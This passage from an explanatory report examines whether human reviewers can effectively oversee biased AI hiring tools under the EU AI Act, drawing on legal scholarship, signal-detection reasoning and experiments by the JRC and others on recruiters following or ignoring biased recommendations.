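It is a weaker answer to Elish, whose article is about how the press and the public assign blame, particularly in the United States, rather than legal liability. The firm could compensate an applicant, discipline the recruiter and keep using the same tool. Elish adds that public perceptions of fault can influence official inquiries, and that people who believe they were at fault may not use their rights.

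Moral crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could detect the fault only from patients' reports of pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Biased hiring resembles this case more than a reactor accident, because it usually comes to light slowly, through statistics. This suggests that recruiters might escape some of the blame.

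The oversight duties could make it harder for the recruiter to say that nobody could have known, once the firm has trained them to watch for anomalies and automation bias. Crootof and colleagues warned that the draft Act's emphasis on increasing overseers' capacities might overload them or set them up for blame. They think it can be legitimate to hold someone responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that human oversight arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility without scapegoating.

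### Twelve doubtful assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of these doubts. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) challenges twelve common assumptions:

- **About the technology:** systems will stay within the conditions their designers planned for, and will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **About people and systems together:** automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; overseers have the authority to decide; they have working tools for overriding the system; people and machines do better together; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
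- **About overseers:** they know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to reduce risks and treat people fairly.

Several of these assumptions failed together in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, employment offices there used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category. According to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

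The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation", under which a deployer should treat a system as if it operated autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. If the recruiter nearly always followed the ranking, the firm would have to treat the tool's 12-point gap between men and women as a gap in its own decisions, and could no longer assume that someone would correct it.

This resembles the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, but the EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation or claiming that every recommendation tool makes automated decisions. The proposal also sets no threshold for heavy reliance. Agreement rates alone would not be enough to set one, since a recruiter who accepts 95% of a good tool's recommendations may be doing the job well. Once the presumption applies, the deployer's task is to provide effective human oversight, for instance through an interface that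 encourages critical thinking. The EDPS thus still thinks oversight can work and recommends practical measures to improve it.

### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". It makes sense in control engineering, where a human operator receives information from a robot's sensors and sends instructions back. They argue that decision systems have no such return path. An applicant sends in a CV and gets a rejection. Calling the recruiter part of a loop does not show what the recruiter saw, when they could intervene or whether they made any difference.

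"Humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, means using talk of human involvement to make a system look good while leaving out uncomfortable facts. The law can encourage this. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim that a human was involved in theirs.

The paper suggests asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing. A software company that advertised "recruiters always make the final decision" would have to show how often recruiters change the ranking and whether the shortlists get better as a result. This is a demanding test for a new product, though a trial with invented applications could provide some evidence. The paper is an argument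 about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is.

### How much of the argument survives

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is empirical, and it may hold only in some conditions. Green calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better support, and mentions promising methods such as having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. If the recruiter oversaw the tool well with such support, the claim would not hold for that tool, and the assurance would no longer be false.

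The effect of oversight also depends on the quality of the tool. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the combination brought gains where the AI alone was no better than people. A recruiter may therefore improve the decisions made with a weak hiring tool but worsen those made with a strong one.

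Crootof and colleagues report that when Michigan used an automated system to detect unemployment benefit fraud, 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when somebody reviewed them. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so review might not explain the whole difference. Review probably helped a lot, but 44% is clearly too high an error rate for it to be the main safeguard.

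Other parts of the argument would hold even if overseers were excellent. Green argues that better oversight would make it harder to oppose systems that are unjust however accurately they work. This is a moral premise, so no experiment on reviewers could refute it. It is a weak objection to ranking job applications, which few people consider wrong in itself, and a stronger one to mass surveillance. Green also argues that overseers distract attention from the leaders who chose the system, which would still apply to a very good recruiter overseeing a tool that someone else chose.

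Better support would not remove the tension between consistency and discretion either. Green thinks this tension leaves oversight without a clear measure of success. That seems too pessimistic for hiring, at least if the firm records and compares the reasons for overrides.

The case for putting the burden on institutions holds even if oversight sometimes works, because nobody can tell in advance whether a particular recruiter will catch a particular tool's mistakes. The firm and the software company can find out by testing the recruiter and the tool together before the tool ranks any real applicants, but a rejected applicant has no way to find out.

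## The case that oversight works only if it is designed and tested

A firm that wants to test its recruiter and its hiring tool together must first decide what the recruiter should be able to do. Researchers who have worked on this question take a position between supporters and sceptics of human oversight. They accept much of the evidence that people oversee machines badly, but trace many failures to things companies can change, such as confusing screens, heavy workloads and poor incentives. The AI Act requires rather little of what these researchers recommend, though it allows nearly all of it.

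### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change the system's output or its effects. The recruiter has it if moving an applicant from 140th place onto the interview list gets that applicant an interview. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. If a manager routinely restores the tool's top 48, the recruiter's override button is a pseudo-option.

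Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a response. The recruiter needs to know that the model was trained on data about past hires and that career breaks lower its scores, but doesn't need to understand its mathematics. The recruiter also needs figures for the whole pool to notice a gap between men and women.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Someone reading the 150th application of the day may have stopped paying attention without noticing.

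An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A prejudiced recruiter could meet the other conditions and use them to push women further down the list. Sterz and colleagues also describe a more ordinary problem in hiring, where the same person must prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. The recruiter at the invented firm has both duties, which conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to add applicants who appear weaker. Some of these applicants may appear weaker only because the tool scored them badly, so the conflict may be partly illusory, but the recruiter will still feel it.

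According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. This helps with the worry that firms will blame the nearest human. If the screen never showed the gap between men and women, and the recruiter had no other way to find it, the recruiter was not morally responsible for missing it. (The researchers caution against reading this as a legal test.)

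Article 14 of the Act covers most of these conditions. Its points on overriding and stopping the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and those on understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access. Intentions have little direct equivalent, because the Act regulates what people do. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input. A recruiter might understand why the tool gave an applicant a low score for experience without learning that it had failed to read the second column of her CV.

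The account is deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because the amount depends on the setting. It is therefore useful as a checklist for designing the recruiter's job, but it is a poor way to test whether the recruiter does the job well.

### Designing for distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Automation bias in the AI Act*, focuses on institutions rather than individuals. Laux argues for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing human oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. This borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens can reasonably trust a government whose elections, courts and separated powers are all designed on the assumption that officials may fail. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in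 the loop, so ineffective oversight can lead people to trust a system more than they should.

Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, whose judgement helps produce the decision, from second-degree overseers, who check and correct it afterwards. The recruiter is a first-degree overseer, and a colleague who audits last year's shortlists is a second-degree one. Laux's six principles are mainly for public bodies, but most of them translate to the invented firm:

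- **Justification:** the firm explains why it uses the tool and provides evidence that its recruiter can oversee it.
- **Periodical mandates:** outside auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win repeat business.
- **Collective decisions:** several people judge difficult applications, which dilutes any one person's prejudice.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single body has all the power, so whoever audits the shortlists does not also draw them up.
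- **Justiciability and accountability:** rejected applicants can appeal, and can go to court if the appeal fails.
- **Transparency:** the firm discloses how oversight works, how well it performed in tests and whether the human check itself relies on AI.

These principles can conflict. Auditors who rotate have less time to learn how a tool works, and groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. Laux also thinks two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements. He argues that if the Act's two-person rule for biometric identification is meant to improve judgement, it should require a third person. This seems a little harsh, because the rule requires both people to confirm a match. If each wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, independently of the other, both would wrongly confirm only one in a hundred.

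*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The paper gives group fairness as an example of something to monitor across many decisions. At the firm, the recruiter would question individual scores. An analyst would be responsible for finding the 12-point gap between men and women by comparing selection rates over several hiring rounds, and could have the model retrained.

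The dispute with Green is therefore partly about the definition of "oversight". Green uses the word more narrowly and excludes the analyst, whose work is closer to what Green recommends. The two sides still disagree about the recruiter, whose review Green would not rely on without evidence.

### One bias out of many

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find it odd that automation bias is the only one it names. Overseers are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe, and to algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a person over an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. The Act's legislative history doesn't explain why Article 14 names only automation bias.

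Naming a single bias may push overseers towards the opposite error. A software company worried about Article 14 could design its screen to cast doubt on every score. The recruiter would then rely less on the tool but also overturn more correct rankings, harming the firm and the applicants who lost their places. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of mistake because it at least leaves the decision with a person.

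The Act also divides responsibility awkwardly. It mentions automation bias only in the provider's duty, although the deployer controls many of the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the deployer's duties in Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the deployer would have to enable awareness of automation bias as far as it controls the causes. This reading is plausible, but no court can confirm it until the duties apply.

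Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that an on-screen notice would not be enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view evidence that automation bias occurred could count as evidence of a breach.

Such evidence would be hard to get. If the recruiter left a good applicant in 140th place, they may have deferred to the tool or simply agreed with it. One decision is rarely enough to tell which, and re-enacting the whole process experimentally would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on psychologists, who could examine the working conditions and the system's records. If timestamps showed that the recruiter had handled 200 applications in 20 minutes, or six seconds each, an expert could say with some confidence that nobody had read them.

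An authority would also need to know what an unbiased recruiter would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a provider that promises to keep every group's selection rate to at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the recruiter's supervisor might reasonably consider the process fair. A court would not have to accept either view, because it would apply equality law, not the provider's rule.

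Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases. The requirements could then change as the evidence improved. Companies would also have to keep up with a field whose findings often conflict.

### Oversight as signal detection

A recruiter overseeing an AI system is useless if they object to none of its outputs or to all of them, though for different reasons. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe the difference using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make judgements from uncertain evidence. In this theory, sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell unfair outputs from fair ones, and response bias is how readily they object, given some evidence of unfairness.

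Suppose the tool scores 1,000 applicants over five hiring rounds, and 50 of the scores are unfair. The recruiter flags 60% of the unfair scores and 20% of the fair ones, and so catches 30 unfair scores, misses 20 and wrongly flags 190 fair ones. Only 30 of the 220 flags, or about 14%, are right, even though the recruiter is three times as likely to flag an unfair score as a fair one, because fair scores are so much more common.

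Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure of this recruiter. The recruiter judges 790 of the 1,000 scores correctly, or 79%, while someone who never objected would judge 95% correctly.

The standard measure of sensitivity, *d′*, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For this recruiter, *d′* is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. Flagging scores at random would give a *d′* of zero. The table shows what happens if the recruiter becomes more or less cautious with the same sensitivity, or if training raises *d′* to about 2.1.

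| Recruiter | Unfair scores caught | Unfair scores missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30 | 20 | 190 | 14% |
| Needs stronger evidence to object | 15 | 35 | 50 | 23% |
| Objects on weaker evidence | 40 | 10 | 380 | 10% |
| Trained to tell the difference better | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |

If a recruiter uses a stricter threshold for flagging scores as unfair, the flags are more reliable but the recruiter misses more unfair scores. Only better sensitivity, the ability to tell unfair scores from fair ones, improves both results. A warning that makes the recruiter suspicious of every score may just lower the threshold, so that the recruiter catches more unfair scores but also flags more fair ones. An evaluation that counts only the unfair scores caught would mistake this for better oversight.

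The right threshold depends on how rare unfair scores are and how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives a formula for it. In the example, there are 19 fair scores for every unfair one. If a miss and a false alarm mattered equally, the recruiter should object only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from an unfair score as from a fair one. The recruiter actually objects at a ratio of about 1.4, which makes sense only if a miss is roughly 14 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold may be about right if a flag only prompts a colleague to reread the application, but it is much too low if a flag gives one applicant another's interview place.

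Another way to make the flags more accurate is to give the recruiter fewer fair scores to check. Sterz and colleagues mention software that could pick out the applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair. If it removed 800 fair scores and kept all 50 unfair ones, the same recruiter would catch 30 unfair scores with only 30 false alarms, so half the flags would be right. This is optimistic, because the remaining 150 fair scores would probably be the hardest to tell from unfair ones, and the software could also remove unfair scores by mistake.

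All of these figures depend on knowing which scores are unfair. Langer and colleagues stress that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness. In the trainee scheme, the tool shortlisted 30 men and 18 women, but qualified men and qualified women had the same chance of being shortlisted. A recruiter who objects to that shortlist has correctly detected unfairness if fairness means equal selection rates, but has raised a false alarm if it means equal chances for qualified applicants.

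### Measures that might help

The design of an interface can change an overseer's threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that gives recommendations with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses, and finds that two designs can produce the same overall performance but different patterns of error. Expertise did not prevent this. A firm that compared two interfaces only by recruiters' accuracy could therefore pick the one that led recruiters to miss more cases of unfairness.

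Many researchers recommend that overseers form their own view before they see the machine's output. This is meant to reduce anchoring, in which the first figure people see pulls their judgement towards it and makes them notice evidence that fits. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for themselves seems to partly counter anchoring, though people like the system less. But *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which requiring independent assessments took more time and did not improve oversight. The researchers think independent assessments might still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, and they want further tests in realistic settings, including with dedicated training.

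If the recruiter judged first, they would have to read all 200 applications without the ranking, which would remove much of the firm's reason for buying the tool. The firm could save time by having the recruiter do this for a random 20 and comparing the recruiter's views with the scores.

Some evidence supports the Act's emphasis on awareness. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, so experienced recruiters might react differently.

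Practice with real mistakes probably teaches more. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had encountered system errors in training became better at identifying them later. This supports the "forced error" exercises that Spain's AI supervisor recommends, but it doesn't show that occasional planted cases would keep a recruiter alert during months of routine work.

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with two colleagues, in which people received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of the algorithm helped more of them identify the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. Walter concludes that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. Feedback on past decisions improved both. Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting a system's output, but not feedback.

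Walter expects feedback to work best when the algorithm, the task and the people stay the same. In hiring, feedback is also incomplete, because the firm can learn how its trainees performed but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. The recruiter would hear about bad hires but almost never about good people the tool passed over. Interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants in each round would give the firm some information about them.

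Selection rates by group are easier to collect, and they can be shared with others besides the recruiter. The paper on the medical experiment suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect bias at scale. Employers and software companies probably have the same advantage over recruiters.

The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence score with each output and refer unclear cases to a person. In hiring, this would direct recruiters' time to borderline applicants. It is less useful against bias, because a model trained on prejudiced decisions can give a high confidence score when it marks an applicant down for a career break.

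Sterz and colleagues list time pressure and exhaustion among the things that undermine oversight, but they don't say how much time overseers need. False alarms add to the workload. If a colleague spent 15 minutes reviewing each of the recruiter's 220 flags, the reviews would take 55 hours, including 47.5 hours on scores that were fair. Better training could therefore save the firm time as well as help the recruiter catch more unfair scores.

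*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers need work they find meaningful and motivating, because an interface cannot make them care. Having to justify decisions may also help, but Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring a report after each override may lead people to stop overriding. The firm could avoid this by asking the recruiter to explain a random sample of decisions, including some that followed the ranking.

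### Making tests compulsory

Since no single measure works reliably, some researchers want the law to require evidence that a particular oversight arrangement works. Walter proposed in 2023 that the checks providers carry out before sale should include mandatory tests of human oversight. The simplest test would compare the results under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, Walter went further and called for randomised controlled trials, which would randomly assign cases or people to different forms of oversight.

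Walter also proposes what should happen after a failed test. If overseers make a system's decisions worse, the law should limit or prohibit their involvement. If the system is biased and overseers can't prevent the bias, nobody should use the system in its current form. Lawmakers adopted neither rule. The draft European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on testing for automation bias, but a provider could pass such a test and still sell a tool whose overseers never notice discrimination.

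Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare testing with using a checklist. An auditor could tick off that a stop button exists, that the recruiter has had training and that somebody has explained automation bias. This is quick, but the auditor could approve oversight that does nothing. A proper test would record whether overseers caught the system's errors while monitoring it for a set period. It would need people who know how to run such studies, and the results might not apply to another firm. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and tests, for example by requiring a test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

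Laux and Ruschemeier say testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. A provider could spread some of that cost across its customers by running one large trial for all of them. The trial would show whether the interface works, but not whether the recruiter using it at a particular firm has enough time and authority.

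Even with unlimited money, a pass mark for overseers would be hard to set. Suppose a regulator required them to catch 80% of unfair scores. The recruiter in the example, who catches 60%, could pass by objecting on weaker evidence, but would then raise 190 more false alarms. A pass mark therefore has to limit false alarms as well. The right balance depends on what happens after a score is flagged, so it would differ between firms using the same tool.

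Small tests are also unreliable. If the firm planted ten unfair scores and required the recruiter to catch at least eight, a recruiter who normally catches 60% would pass about one time in six, and one who normally catches 80% would fail about one time in three. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity across several exercises for this reason.

Walter's comparison with the system alone avoids an arbitrary detection rate, but it still needs a way to count mistakes. Without the recruiter, 50 unfair scores would stand. If every flag reversed a score, the recruiter would correct 30 of them but spoil 190 fair ones, leaving 210 wrong results. If a colleague reviewed the flags and rejected all the false alarms, only 20 wrong results would remain. The outcome depends on how the recruiter's flags are handled, so a test has to cover the whole procedure.

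Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could defend whatever they did as the best possible option. A firm can at least guard against fooling itself by writing down its fairness standard and pass mark before the test, even if both are somewhat arbitrary.

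## Whether reviewers notice and correct biased outputs

Few employers publish tests of their own recruiters, so most evidence on whether reviewers catch biased outputs comes from researchers' experiments. On the whole, the results support sceptics of human oversight, who expect reviewers to miss most of the bias or add their own, more than supporters, who expect reviewers to catch at least some of it. Reviewers mostly ignore the tool in some experiments and copy it in others.

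### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. These people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

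The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and a "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

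The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so users did not have to discover the bias themselves. The screen also graded each characteristic separately, so a user might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The recruiter at the invented firm has a much harder task, because the firm's tool penalises career breaks and no notice mentions women.

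Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, gives an estimate that works out at about a 54% chance of a woman being picked over an otherwise identical man. This is a little odd, since 51% of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. They also tended to favour applicants from their own country.

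The AI's advice had a small effect. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often.

The two AIs did affect who was chosen:

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | Slight preference for women | Preference for applicants from the professional's own country |
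| **Fair AI** | No clear preference | German professionals still favoured Germans |
| **Generic AI** (favoured men and Germans) | Preference for women disappeared or reversed | Professionals chose Italians less often |

The two publications differ on how far the generic AI reversed the preference for women. The conference paper reports discrimination against women overall. The full report, which breaks the results down in more detail, finds this discrimination among male professionals and a weaker effect among female ones.

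Leaving gender out of the tool therefore seems to have helped, but leaving nationality out did not remove the reviewers' existing bias. Gaudeul and colleagues also checked whether fair advice might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them a reliable baseline to adjust. They found no sign of this, as the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

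The experiment's main weakness is that the professionals had little skill to contribute. With or without AI, the HR professionals picked applicants who had solved about 60 sums correctly on average, which is no better than picking at random. A recruiter reading CVs for a familiar job can probably do better. Following the generic AI every time would have raised the average to about 65, but this figure may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

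### How ignored advice can still change decisions

The professionals in this experiment followed the fair and unfair AIs equally often, but followed neither much. The JRC's summaries of the experiment are therefore both accurate, though they seem to contradict each other. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

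Advice that reviewers mostly ignore can still change which group they favour if their own bias is small. Suppose reviewers choose 1,000 times between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. On the JRC's estimate, reviewers working alone would pick about 540 women. If a tool that favoured men lowered the share of women picked by five percentage points, they would pick about 490. Anyone checking individual decisions would see reviewers disagree with the tool nearly half the time and might conclude that it had no influence, even though it had turned a small preference for women into a small preference for men.

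Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that they followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But the experiment does not clearly show that people used their preferences to decide when to trust the AI. Preferences had about the same influence when there was no AI to follow, and even someone who ignored the AI would agree with it more often when its recommendations matched their preferences.

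### Company interest and fairness

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They generally saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people".

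Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is. In the main survey, the professionals rated fairness and efficiency as about equally important, with an average of 2.7 on a four-point scale where 2.5 was neutral. People may value fairness when surveyed and still defer to their employer when the two conflict.

Professionals who used the generic AI rated it as no less fair than users of the fair AI rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them that the generic AI used gender and nationality. The interviews suggest that these professionals may have noticed the bias and considered it legitimate.

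If so, a clearer screen would not help them much. Sterz and colleagues' condition that overseers need fitting intentions becomes more important, and so do the firm's instructions. The professionals asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A firm that told its recruiter in writing to question any penalty for career breaks would at least make clear that fairness was part of the recruiter's job.

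### Stereotypes and selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice more readily when it matches one's own stereotypes. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for this and for automation bias in three Dutch experiments.

Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted each teacher's future performance, and a short written evaluation by an HR officer. Some participants learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others learned that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. In the second and third experiments, the researchers gave that teacher a Moroccan surname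 in half the cases.

The table shows the share of participants who followed the score by letting the lowest-scoring teacher go. The comparison by surname covers only participants of Dutch descent.

| Experiment | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | n/a | n/a |
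| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Participants showed no automation bias in any of the studies, at least in the sense of trusting an algorithm more than a human expert. About nine in ten overrode the score, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Selective adherence appeared only in Study 2. In Study 3 the pattern reversed, and the civil servants were less likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan surname.

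The evidence for selective adherence in Study 2 is fairly weak. The difference of 3.7 percentage points is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042, against 0.083 in a two-sided test). Most of it came from people who saw the consultants' scores, of whom 6.2% let the teacher go if she had a Dutch surname and 12.9% if she had a Moroccan one. Among people who saw an algorithm's scores, 10.6% let her go if she had a Dutch surname and 11.6% if she had a Moroccan one. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so it does not show that algorithms are safer. But the one-point gap in the algorithm group is little evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

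Study 3 took place weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought respectable, particularly since a government-owned research programme ran the survey. It is hard to tell without a similar survey from before the scandal. If the scandal did make them more careful, awareness of discrimination can help reviewers avoid bias, but no one knows how long the effect lasts.

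### Screening applicants with a biased AI

These Dutch experiments predate the spread of language models in recruitment, and they showed participants the score alongside strong evidence against it. More recent work suggests that people follow a biased AI much more readily when the candidates look about equally good.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI, whose racial preferences were based on estimates of bias in real systems. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants saw five candidates at a time: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one candidate who lacked the qualifications for the job and helped hide the study's purpose.

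HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the HR trade press, reports that people who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased towards either group, people favoured the same group. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time, and their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

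Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. The 90% figure suggests that even severe bias was not obvious enough to make most of them decide differently. Wilson, Sim and colleagues also found that the AI's recommendations could, in some circumstances, still sway people who thought they were poor or unimportant. A recruiter who sincerely tells an auditor "I don't really trust the tool" may therefore still be reproducing its bias.

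The three sets of experiments used different measures, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Experiments | Reviewers | What they saw besides the advice | How often they followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Citizens and civil servants | A written evaluation that conflicted with it | About 5–12% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Six characteristics and their own stated preferences | About 55% at most, where 50% is chance |
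| Wilson, Sim and colleagues | People outside HR | CVs, mostly of qualified candidates | About 90% when the AI was severely biased |

One plausible reading is that people use an AI's advice to break ties. They override it when the evidence against it is plain, and follow it when they have no strong reason to prefer anyone. This would make human oversight a weaker check on discrimination, because a biased ranking does much of its harm among applicants of similar merit. A recruiter with one interview place left and two equally good applicants makes no obvious mistake by picking the one with the higher score, but over hundreds of such choices, a ranking biased against women would leave fewer women with interviews.

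Other differences could also explain the gap. The JRC paid professionals according to results and asked for their preferences before showing them any advice, which resembles the common recommendation that overseers form their own view first. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested people who do not hire for a living. No one seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

Overseers may also look for the wrong bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an audit of ten language models in which seven were biased against men in at least one of three industries. The models it names, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are old, and the direction of the bias may depend on how the task and the job description are worded. Still, a recruiter trained to spot only bias against women might not notice a tool that marked men down.

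### When there is no recommendation to override

All of these experiments gave people a definite recommendation to accept or reject. In ordinary recruitment, AI may influence a decision long before anyone receives such a recommendation. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was helping to define job requirements, write interview scoring criteria and summarise what candidates had said.

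This kind of influence is hard to override. If a summary leaves out an applicant's explanation of her career break, the recruiter will not see anything wrong with the summary. To catch the omission, the recruiter would have to go back to the recording, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

The recruiters reported only small gains in efficiency, and many felt they had little choice about using AI, because of pressure from managers or because applicants were using it too. Surati and colleagues also warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing skills, which would make them worse at overseeing AI in future. The interviews show that a recruiter's sense of being in control is poor evidence of oversight, but they cannot show whether hiring became more or less biased. The sample was also small and self-selected, with 19 people interviewed out of 560 contacted on LinkedIn.

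### Whether explanations help

The JRC's experiment is a fairly strong test of the Act's assumption that interpretable output improves oversight, because each grade came with a breakdown showing the effect of gender and nationality. Users of the generic AI did not follow it less often or rate it as less fair. How much people said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how much they followed it.

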